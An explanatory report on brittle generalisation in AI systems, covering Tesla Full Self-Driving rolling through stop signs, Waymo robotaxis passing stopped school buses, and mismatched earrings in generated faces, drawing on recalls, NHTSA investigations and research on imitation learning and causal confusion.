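# Brittle generalisation of AI systems: self-driving cars that ignore stop signs and generated faces with visible errors

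## What brittle generalisation is, and how driving systems and image generators learn

Brittle generalisation is a pattern of failure in artificial intelligence systems that learn from examples. Such a system performs well on inputs like those it learned from but fails sharply when the inputs change in ways that people find trivial. Many of the best-known cases come from driving, image recognition and image generation, and involve tasks a child could get right, such as recognising a stop sign or a school bus, or drawing a hand with the right number of fingers.

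In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around it and past its extended stop arm, the hinged sign that swings out to halt traffic. Waymo is Alphabet's self-driving company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the file that opened its investigation.

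A much less harmful failure occurs in computer-generated portraits, where a convincing face may have a different earring in each ear. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, had annotators inspect a hundred faces from each of five image generators. Among the faces with earrings, the left and right earrings didn't match in more than half of the images from each of the three oldest generators, which is more often than real people wear mismatched pairs. The annotators found no mismatched earrings in the images from GPT-5, the newest of the five.

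Both errors are surprising because the systems seem to do the hard part well. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and the generated portraits have plausible skin, hair and light. We expect a person who can drive across a city to know what a stop arm means. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) names the habit of expecting AI to have the same nature as human intelligence, and describes it as the reason the behaviour of image classifiers can look so strange. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied this habit in lab experiments in *Human Learning about AI*. Their subjects treated an AI's failure on a task that humans find easy as highly informative about its general performance. This led to predictable mistakes, since a system can fail an easy task and still perform well overall. Surprise at an error is therefore a good reason to investigate what went wrong inside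 the system, but a poor measure of how bad the system is.

### The basic terms

The training distribution is the range of situations in the data a system learned from, and how often each one occurs. For someone who learned to drive in a dry, flat town, it consists of dry, flat roads. Frequency matters because a situation can be in the data but too rare to have much effect on what the system learns.

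Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it encounters in use, like a driver's first winter in the mountains. Most shifts are accidental, but people can also cause them deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, though a person would see little or no change in its meaning, such as a stop sign with a few carefully placed stickers.

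A cue is any feature of the input that a system can use to make a decision. The cues for a stop sign include its eight-sided shape, its red colour, the word on it and its position at a junction. A driver can recognise a snow-covered stop sign by its shape alone.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but relies on a cue other than the intended one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image recogniser that appears to identify cows but fails when they aren't standing on grass, because it was relying largely on the grass.

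A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes its input or what it is about to produce. It can be shallow or deep, like a guest's knowledge of a friend's kitchen. In the dark, a guest who remembers only the view from the hall door will struggle to find the light switch after coming in from the garden, while one who knows the layout can find it from either side. A shallow representation captures the surface features that usually accompany a thing but leaves out the structure or meaning that connects them. For example, a network might encode a face as skin, hair and two bits of metal, without encoding that the bits of metal are a pair of earrings.

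### How a driving system is built

The traditional design divides driving among separate programs, or modules, that run in sequence. As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes them, perception uses sensor data to detect and classify objects, mark out where the car can drive, and estimate where everything is and how fast it is moving. Prediction forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a safe and comfortable path for the car, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. To handle a stopped school bus, such a system would have to detect the bus and its stop arm, predict that the bus will stay put and that children may step out, and plan to wait.

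Engineers like this arrangement because they can test, repair or replace one module at a time, but it is weak where one module connects to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that perception may be tuned to score well on detection measures that have little to do with planning, and that the planner may receive a summary that leaves out information the sensors captured. In early systems a programmer decided what the summary of each object contained, perhaps the type of vehicle, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. If the entry for a bus has no field for a stop arm, the planner cannot respond to one, even if the camera captured it clearly.

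The alternative is a single network that runs from camera to steering. ALVINN, an experimental driving system of the late 1980s, used a neural network to turn images of the road into steering commands, and PilotNet later did the same on real roads with a much larger network and recordings of human driving. The usual training method is imitation learning: engineers record what people did in many situations and adjust the network until it reproduces those actions. This saves them from writing rules by hand, but the network can pick up whatever habits the drivers had. Guan and colleagues describe how its errors can also compound. Once the network strays a little from what a human driver would have done, it reaches situations that are rare in the recordings, where it is more likely to err again.

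Most current systems fall somewhere between these designs, and readers can no longer infer much about a system's design from the label "end-to-end". In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov describes end-to-end as a way of training. Engineers can keep separate modules and still send the error signal from the final driving decision back through all of them, so that each module learns to produce output that is useful to the others.

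Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's own system as working this way. One component combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into a set of objects. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road ahead. A third uses both results to predict what other road users will do and generate a path, which a separate validation layer checks. Understanding AI suspects that the objects are learned lists of numbers. Some of the numbers would indicate whether a thing is a fire truck or a stop sign, and others might encode the position of a pedestrian's head and arms. Such a list would be a representation in the sense defined above, in a format that no programmer chose.

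Tesla, Waymo's main rival in the United States, describes its software as an "end-to-end driving network" in a November 2026 social media post, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against the pure form of that design because it is hard to understand how a network that turns raw pixels into steering reaches its decisions. Waymo is not a neutral party, and Understanding AI thinks the difference between the companies is smaller than either admits. But being able to inspect a system does matter for diagnosing failures. If a system produces a list of objects as an intermediate step, an engineer can check whether the stop arm was on it, whereas a network that goes straight from pixels to steering may leave no such list.

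### Driver assistance and driverless cars

A driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. The standards body SAE International classes this as Level 2 on its automation scale. NHTSA describes the driver's role as "You Drive, You Monitor". A driverless system, such as a Level 4 robotaxi, does all the driving, but only within a restricted area or under restricted conditions.

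Tesla's customers use a supervised version of Full Self-Driving, and the company also runs driverless cars in Texas, as Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports. Tesla says the two share a vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a representation, so the same learned component can be used under very different legal arrangements.

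This distinction also affects what we can learn from a failure. An attentive driver in a supervised car will often brake before a mistake plays out, and the mistake may then leave little trace in the public record. Nobody inside a robotaxi corrects its mistakes, but a person elsewhere may be involved through remote assistance. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, defines remote assistance as information or advice from a distant human to a car that is driving itself.

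### How a GAN and a diffusion model produce a face

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train together, as *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights* (2020) explains. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of these images and real photographs and classifies each as real or generated. Over many rounds, training improves the discriminator's classifications and adjusts the generator to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator learns only from the discriminator's output, without being given a definition of a face or a rule that ears come in pairs. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and the generator produces a new face from each new set of random numbers. The three older generators in the study by Guo and colleagues are all GANs,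 two of them from the widely studied StyleGAN family.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into a photograph, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the picture is left. The network receives the mixture x = a·p + b·n, where p is the photograph, n is the noise, and a and b set the proportions. It must estimate n, and training adjusts it to bring the estimate as close as possible to the noise the program added. To produce a new face, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes some of that and repeats the process over many steps. The broad layout of the head tends to emerge before fine detail such as pores and eyelashes. In many models, such as Stable Diffusion, a written description steers each step, so a user can ask for an old man in a hat. Guo and colleagues class the GPT-5 generator as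 a multimodal large language model, one that handles pictures as well as text, rather than placing it in either family.

Both methods can leave artefacts, meaning visible or measurable errors that a photograph would not contain. The mismatched earrings are one.

### Four places where a failure can start

When a self-driving car passes a school bus's extended stop arm, something went wrong between light reaching the camera and the wheels moving, and it matters a good deal where the fault occurred.

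The system may have failed to detect the stop arm at all, so its representation of the scene did not include one.

The car may instead have detected the cue but misjudged the situation. Waymo reported a fault of this sort in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars yielded to school buses, then moved off because their software determined that they might be in the way. A recall is a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect and its remedy, which may be only a software update.

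A system may also follow a rule or habit that people gave it. One version of Tesla's driver-assistance software had a feature that let the car roll slowly through some stop signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* lists its conditions, including an all-way stop, a speed below 5.6 mph and no relevant pedestrians or moving cars nearby. The software therefore had to recognise an all-way stop to use the feature. Imitation learning can produce similar behaviour without any written rule if the drivers in the recordings rolled through stop signs.

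Finally, the system may act on a human's wrong answer. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that the worker replied "No" and the car drove on.

Only some of these would be evidence of a shallow representation. A missed cue is the strongest candidate, provided the cue was visible. If a truck hid the sign, a human driver would have missed it too. A misjudgement is harder to interpret. The network may encode a stopped school bus only as a large obstacle, or it may encode the scene well while the planner ranks two goals in the wrong order. A programmed rule is not evidence of shallowness, and neither is a copied habit. A network that rolls through stop signs because the human drivers it learned from did so has learned what the data contained. The remote worker's error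 is a human error, although the car's need for help suggests that its software had low confidence about something most adults would recognise at a glance.

The question is slightly different for image generators, because they have no scene to detect. For the earrings, the question is whether the network encoded the two as a pair but drew them wrongly, or never linked them. *Exposing GAN-generated Faces* attributes such errors to a lack of understanding of facial anatomy. That may well be right, but it is an inference from the finished pictures.

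Behaviour alone seldom settles these questions. In both the faulty judgement in the recall and the wrong answer in Austin, a bystander would have seen a car stop for a bus and then go. NHTSA's investigators evidently did not expect video to be enough. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), they asked Waymo for footage, the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. They also asked for further views of perception and planning wherever the footage left the behaviour unexplained. Even a known cause may not account for the next incident. In November 2026 the agency opened a new query because most of the school-bus violations had come after Waymo's fix, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency had yet to determine their causes.

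Success is just as ambiguous. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a test on data similar to the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both give the right answers. They describe laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had appeared to be using subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats see colour poorly, but they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for the odour.

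## Tesla cars that roll through stop signs: a programmed feature, then a habit copied from drivers

Outsiders usually have to guess why a car runs a stop sign, but Tesla explained its first rolling stops in the recall report it filed with NHTSA in January 2022. Its engineers had designed the cars to do it. By August 2023 Tesla was demonstrating new software, in which a network trained on recordings of human drivers replaced almost all the hand-written driving code. The car running this software also rolled through a stop sign, a habit the network had copied from the drivers.

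### A setting for rolling stops

Tesla introduced the feature on 20 October 2020, in an update for the small group of customers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an early version of its supervised system. By the time of the recall, 53,822 cars had the affected software. A car would roll through a junction only if all of these conditions held:

- the driver had turned the feature on in the settings;
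- the car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road into the junction has a stop sign;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- the software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility on the approach was sufficient;
- every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any one of them failed, the car came to a complete stop.

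The feature's conditions show that the rolling was a design choice, not a failure to see the sign. A car that had missed the sign would have crossed at its normal speed, on fast roads as well as slow ones, whether or not anyone was in the way. The conditions are similar to the reasons a human driver might give for rolling through an empty junction. They don't prove that the cameras read every sign, because a map may have supplied some of the information the feature needed, such as the speed limits.

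According to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, drivers had to opt in to the rolling-stop feature through what Tesla called "Assertive" mode, and the feature appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that there were no safety issues because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. NHTSA held that federal law forbids unsafe designs even when the manufacturer chose them on purpose.

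Tesla met the agency twice that January and agreed to the recall the day after the second meeting. It knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature. The recall used a software update to switch the feature off and did not change how the cars detected signs.

### The second recall

Stop signs came up again a year later. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which covers 362,758 cars, Tesla listed four situations in which FSD Beta might break local traffic laws or customs before some drivers intervened:

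- driving through certain junctions on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for a while;
- how long the car appeared to stand still at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was at the junction;
- adjusting its speed where the speed limit changes;
- leaving a turn-only lane to carry on straight ahead.

NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla on 25 January 2023 and asked for a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and described the recall as voluntary. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

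This second report is much less useful for diagnosis. In 2022 Tesla described the cause in detail, but this time it entered "NR", for not reported. On stop signs, the report refers to the "perceived duration" of the car's stationary position, which leaves unclear whether the cars stopped too briefly or didn't quite stop. The remedy was an update to "improve" how the software handled the four situations, a description too vague to show what Tesla changed.

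The mention of empty junctions suggests that the system may have treated a stop sign as an instruction to give way, which would not require it to wait when there was nobody to give way to. An engineer could have written that rule, or a learned component could have picked it up. All four behaviours are also common among human drivers.

### Version 12 and the drivers it learned from

In late August 2023 Musk broadcast a drive through Palo Alto in a Model S running version 12 of the software, accompanied by Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reported Musk's statement that version 11 contained more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for controlling the car and version 12 had basically none. Version 12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. It used a network that had learned to drive from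 video recorded by Tesla cars around the world.

At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign, drove over the painted stop line without halting and continued. Elluswamy said that in the data Tesla had analysed, only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey them because regulators insisted. If the car in the broadcast had received that training, the training was not yet enough to make it stop at every sign.

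Half a percent is a surprisingly low figure, and it depends on what Tesla counted as a stop. A car creeping at half a mile per hour looks stationary to most people, but a speed log would record it as moving. Elluswamy gave the number in passing during a live broadcast, so it is best treated as rough. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a system that learns by copying drivers would have the same problem.

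### Why a good imitator rolls

The reason lies in the mathematics of imitation learning. Let s be the situation, including the camera images and the car's speed, and let a be the action the human driver took. The network's policy, written π(a|s), is the probability it assigns to that action in that situation. A standard training objective is to

minimise E[−log π(a|s)],

where E means the average over all the recordings. The penalty, −log π(a|s), is close to zero when the network gave a high probability to what the driver did. It becomes very large when the network gave that action almost no chance.

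Suppose, to keep things simple, that all approaches to a stop sign look the same and that drivers either stop fully, 0.5% of the time, or roll. If the network stops with probability q, its average penalty is

−0.005 log q − 0.995 log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.005, so the best possible imitator stops once in every 200 approaches. With natural logarithms, its average penalty is about 0.031. A network that stopped 99% of the time would average about 4.58, nearly 150 times as large. More recordings of the same drivers wouldn't help, because they would only let the network estimate the 0.5% more precisely.

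Engineers can change the result by counting each full stop more than once. If each stop has weight w, the best imitator stops with probability

q = 0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995).

In a thousand recorded approaches there are 5 stops and 995 rolls. For the network to stop half the time, each stop must therefore count as much as 199 rolls. For it to stop 99% of the time, each stop must count as much as about 19,700 rolls. Engineers could get the same effect by discarding rolls, but to reach 99% they would have to discard about 19,700 of every 19,701.

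Some models predict a single speed instead of a probability for each action. If such a model is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction is the drivers' average speed. When 0.5% of drivers stop and everyone else rolls at 5 mph, that average is 0.995 × 5 = 4.975 mph, so the car never stops.

| Weight on each full stop | Chance that a probabilistic imitator stops | Speed predicted by an averaging model |
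|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.975 mph |
| 199 | 50% | 2.5 mph |
| 1,791 | 90% | 0.5 mph |
| 19,701 | 99% | 0.05 mph |

In the second row, cars that stopped and cars moving at 5 mph each have half the weight after reweighting, so the model averages them and drives at 2.5 mph, which nobody in the example did. A network that outputs probabilities avoids this averaging. But if it always takes the most likely action, it will roll every time until the weight on the stopping examples passes 199, and stop every time after that.

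Giving recordings of full stops much more weight in training is risky because people who stop fully often have a reason besides the sign, perhaps a pedestrian on the kerb or a police car across the road. If most of the recorded stops have such a reason, the extra weight will teach the network to stop for pedestrians and police cars, and the car may still roll when only the sign is there. To teach the network to stop for the sign alone, engineers need recordings of drivers who stopped at empty junctions, which are the rarest kind.

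### When the network copies the wrong cue

A network can also reproduce the recorded actions for the wrong reason. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells the standard example, in which the training images show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts more than an instant, so when the light is on, the driver is usually still braking a moment later. The network can therefore predict braking very well from the light, without recognising the hazard that made the driver brake.

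Once the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so if it relies on the light, nothing triggers it to start braking when a child steps into the road.

Researchers call this causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues studied it in 2019, and Codevilla and colleagues described a related fault, which they called the inertia problem, the same year. In recordings of city driving, a stationary car usually stays stationary from one moment to the next. A network can learn from this that being stopped is a reason to remain stopped, and then fail to move when the light turns green.

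Causal confusion, a kind of shortcut, is not needed to explain the roll in Palo Alto. If nearly all of the recorded drivers rolled through stop signs, a network trained on them could do the same whether it recognised the signs well or barely at all. The car slowed down, so it was responding to something, but that could have been the sign, the painted line, the shape of the junction or a map. A better test would keep the junction the same and change one cue at a time, as researchers have done in experiments with altered stop signs.

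*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge and reviews several remedies. ChauffeurNet, an early driving network, received its own past motion as an input, but its designers removed this at random during training so that the network couldn't rely on it. PrimeNet's designers added the predictions of a model that sees only a single frame and so has no history to copy. RAD's designers let the network drive in reconstructed 3D scenes, with rewards meant to teach it what its actions cause. This addresses the problem most directly, because a network that brakes only when the brake light is on will crash in the simulation.

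*CausalDrive* (November 2026) argues that copying whole recorded paths mixes up where a driver means to go with how they drive there. Its method trains the two separately in order to learn more from limited recordings. The distinction also applies to stop signs, since a driver who stops and one who rolls through may have the same route in mind and differ only in driving style. In principle, an engineer could correct the style without changing how the car chooses its route.

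Another approach is to add a language model that can describe the scene and explain what the car should do. However, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites results from the CausalDriveBench test, where models' accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with how accurately they predicted the car's path. A model might correctly answer that the car must stop because of the sign, and still plan a path that goes straight past it.

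### Red lights, wrong lanes and a fatal crash

NHTSA's current investigation is mainly about other violations. It opened on 7 October 2025 and covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas with FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document, counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Some complaints describe more than one violation, so the figures by type overlap. A standing federal order requires manufacturers to file the crash reports in the table.

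| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or failing to stop properly for a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Running a stop sign is not one of the categories. Copied habits are also a poor explanation for most of these incidents, because few people drive into oncoming traffic or set off on a red light after stopping for it. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about its layout or map data led the software to make errors. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. These failures look more like brittle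 generalisation than the rolling stops do, though the agency has not yet established their cause.

By 3 December 2025 the count had risen to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include how the software classified the signals and lane markings, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map and what the car planned to do. The answers, due by 19 January 2026, should show whether the software misread a light or read it correctly and ignored it.

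The investigation appears to be still open. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* (2026) mentioned it in October without reporting any outcome. This investigation is easy to confuse with NHTSA's investigation of how FSD drives in poor visibility, which the agency upgraded in March 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

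In October 2025, Tesla revived a faster driving mode named "Mad Max". Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* noted reports of cars in this mode speeding and rolling through stop signs. NHTSA asked Tesla for information, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2025). As with "Assertive" mode, the driver chooses a more aggressive style. But the driving policy is now learned, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rolling comes from that setting and how much from the drivers in the training data.

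The public record can reveal little about a fatal crash. State police reported at the time that a 2019 Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, on 6 July 2025 and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Civic's 82-year-old driver. In September 2026, Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA, using the place, the model, the month and a time within three minutes of the police account. In that report, Tesla had marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

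Tesla redacted the description of the crash and the software version, so it is unclear which system was running. Basic Autopilot is mainly for keeping to a lane on highways. If it was active, it did nothing at the stop sign because Tesla had not built it to respond to stop signs. Electrek thinks FSD is more likely, since stopping at signs is one of its functions, but acknowledges that drivers also use Autopilot on roads it isn't meant for.

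The report gives the Tesla's speed before the crash as 4 mph, which would fit a rolling stop. That fits less well with a fatal impact that set off the Tesla's airbags, so the speed may have been recorded earlier. The driver could also have pressed the accelerator. Without the redacted details, the crash is very weak evidence about what any network had learned.

### Tesla's tests in Europe

The most detailed evidence in the software's favour comes from Tesla's *Article 39*, a file supporting the company's request for exemptions from European rules on driver assistance. Tesla describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and says its handling of traffic rules emerges from this learning. The qualifier "high quality" matters because ordinary drivers rarely stop fully at stop signs. Tesla also employs trained operators to drive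 manually and record examples for the network, and they have covered nearly two million miles in Europe. If these operators stop fully at empty junctions, they give the network examples that ordinary customers rarely provide.

Between June and November 2025, Tesla tested the software on one fixed route in each of six European cities, with a safety driver in the car. The company says it had not trained the network on these routes. The software passed a test if the safety driver did not need to take over. It passed 99.2% of tests at intersections and 97.5% at traffic lights. At stop signs it passed 2,516 of 2,707, or 92.9%, the second-lowest rate among 24 types of situation. Safety drivers took over about nine times as often at stop signs as at intersections. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical.

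This pass rate may include tests in which the car didn't fully stop. Tesla's criteria require a complete stop, but a safety driver who let the car creep over the line would still have recorded a pass. If the car had fully stopped as rarely as the drivers in Elluswamy's figure, and the safety drivers had been strict, it would have failed almost every test. So either Tesla has trained most of the habit out of the network or its safety drivers tolerated some rolling. A log of the car's lowest speed at each sign would show which explanation is right.

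There were also far fewer stop signs than tests. Tesla lists 611 runs over the six routes, an average of between four and five stop signs per run, so the 2,707 tests probably covered a few dozen signs at most. A few difficult signs could account for most of the failures. The daytime results appear to be split by city, and the pass rate at stop signs ranges from 88.1% in one group to 98.6% in another, which might reflect different junctions, different signs or stricter safety drivers.

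Tesla reports that in North America, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But the comparison doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the driving was, and drivers may turn FSD on when conditions are easy. Tesla itself warns against reading the results as causal estimates, and notes that the fixed routes are not representative of normal driving. The collision figures also measure the software together with a human who is supposed to correct it. They are relevant to whether the combination is safe, but they can't show whether the network stops because of the sign.

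European regulators now face a similar question about speed. Tesla has asked for permission to let the car exceed the speed limit it detects in some cases, to keep up with surrounding traffic. Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'* reports that in June 2026 the Swedish Transport Administration opposed approval unless Tesla removes the system's ability to speed. By October, eight EU countries had approved the system anyway, and an EU-wide vote had been delayed until at least December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026).

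An independent test in Belgium suggests that some of the speeding is unrelated to keeping up with traffic. The road-safety group Johanna.be found that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). The car displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones (Landymore, 2026, *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*). It drove on at 50 km/h even though it had correctly identified a 30 km/h sign moments earlier.

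## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Waymo's trouble with school buses is better documented than most failures of driving software, because school buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing traffic and the recall required Waymo to tell NHTSA what had gone wrong. The company's explanation is clear and plausible, but it covers only some of the incidents.

### From Atlanta to the recall

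On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right, where children were getting off. The robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side. NHTSA found that it passed the students and the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus, and then the stop arm. A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

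The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review its own bus footage. A district police officer said that none of its bus drivers had reported a problem, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district had found 12 Waymo violations by October and seven more by 20 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

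Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that it had updated its software. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), which put the total at 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of the five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

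Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district's letter suggests. Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the latest of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. The violation on 1 December is stronger evidence, because the whole fleet had the update by then. District police said the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

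Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed it on 10 December as recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

### How a better-behaved car began to leave too early

Waymo's cars have features meant to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", including city buses and school buses. If a car is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out, it should move. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, these existing features began to cause problems with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car yielding to a school bus would sometimes determine that it was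 blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on.

A simple model shows how this could happen without any change to the planner. Suppose the planner compares V, the penalty for passing a stopped school bus, with p × I, the expected penalty for waiting. Here p is the predicted probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, and I is the penalty for blocking one. The car drives on whenever p × I is greater than V. The numbers in the table are invented, with I set at 10.

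| Software | p | Cost of waiting | Cost of driving on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | The car waits |
| After the August release | 0.6 | 6 | 4 | The car drives on |
| After the fix | 0.6 | 6 | 1,000 | The car waits |

The first two rows use the same planner. Its penalty for passing a school bus was always too low, but this did no harm as long as p stayed below 0.4. Engineers who tested the planner with the old predictions would have seen nothing wrong. They could have tested the new prediction method by itself and found it more accurate on average than the old one. The fault appears only when the planner runs with the new prediction method and a school bus is in front of the car.

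The third row uses Waymo's fix as Waymo described it. The updated software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. With such a large penalty, the car waits whatever the prediction is.

The evidence in the recall report therefore suggests that the fault lay in prediction and priorities rather than in detecting the stop arm. The car had already slowed or stopped for the bus, so it had almost certainly detected the bus. The remedy also depends on the lights and the arm, so it can work only if the software can detect them. Waymo said the update included other improvements around school buses but did not describe them, and some could concern detection.

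This doesn't entirely rule out a fault in the learned parts of the system. A human driver who sees an extended stop arm knows that the bus will stay where it is. A prediction method that made good use of this cue would rarely predict that the bus was waiting for the car to move. The software may have detected the arm without connecting it to what the bus would do next, which would be a fairly shallow representation of a stopped school bus. Or the predictions may have been reasonable and the penalties wrong. Waymo's wording could also cover cases where the car made way for another vehicle, such as a city bus behind it. The recall report is too brief to distinguish these possibilities.

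The case is also an unusual example of distribution shift. Atlanta's streets and school buses changed little between August and October, but the predictions the planner received had changed. Engineers can cause this kind of shift whenever they improve one module without updating the next one.

### Incidents that the stated cause does not fit

By 20 November, Austin and Atlanta had counted 25 violations between them, about twice as many as the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect. Some of the others may have had the same cause without leading to a citation. That was true of the first event on Waymo's own list, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September and then went on. (This is the date of the Atlanta incident, but Waymo did not say where its event took place, and the Atlanta car stopped before it drove on.)

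Other violations happened before the August release that Waymo blames. Atlanta's six go back to May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo wrote that its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of such events, which implies that the cars had sometimes passed stopped school buses before.

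A car with the fault described in the recall report yields and then leaves, but the cars didn't always behave that way. NewsNation reported that in some of the videos the television station KXAN obtained from Austin, the cars did not stop for the bus at all. Other cars drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms, stopped abruptly alongside and then passed the second. Stopping so late looks more like slow detection, or slow recognition of what the arm means, than an attempt to clear the way.

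Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, described the behaviour differently, saying in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign. The bus's stop arm looks like a small stop sign, so a system that had learned to stop at a red octagon, check for traffic and go would behave this way. That rule would be a shortcut, because it works at junctions but not beside a bus. However, this explanation is a guess based on the cars' outward behaviour, and it would not explain why the violations became more frequent after the August release. A record of what made each car start moving again, of the kind NHTSA requested in December, would test it.

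The Atlanta incident that started the investigation may have had yet another cause. Waymo told KXAN that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. This is believable for the start of the manoeuvre, because the stop arm is on the bus's left and the car came from the right, but less convincing for the end, when the car drove along the bus's left side. Even without seeing the arm, a person who saw children getting off a school bus would have known to wait.

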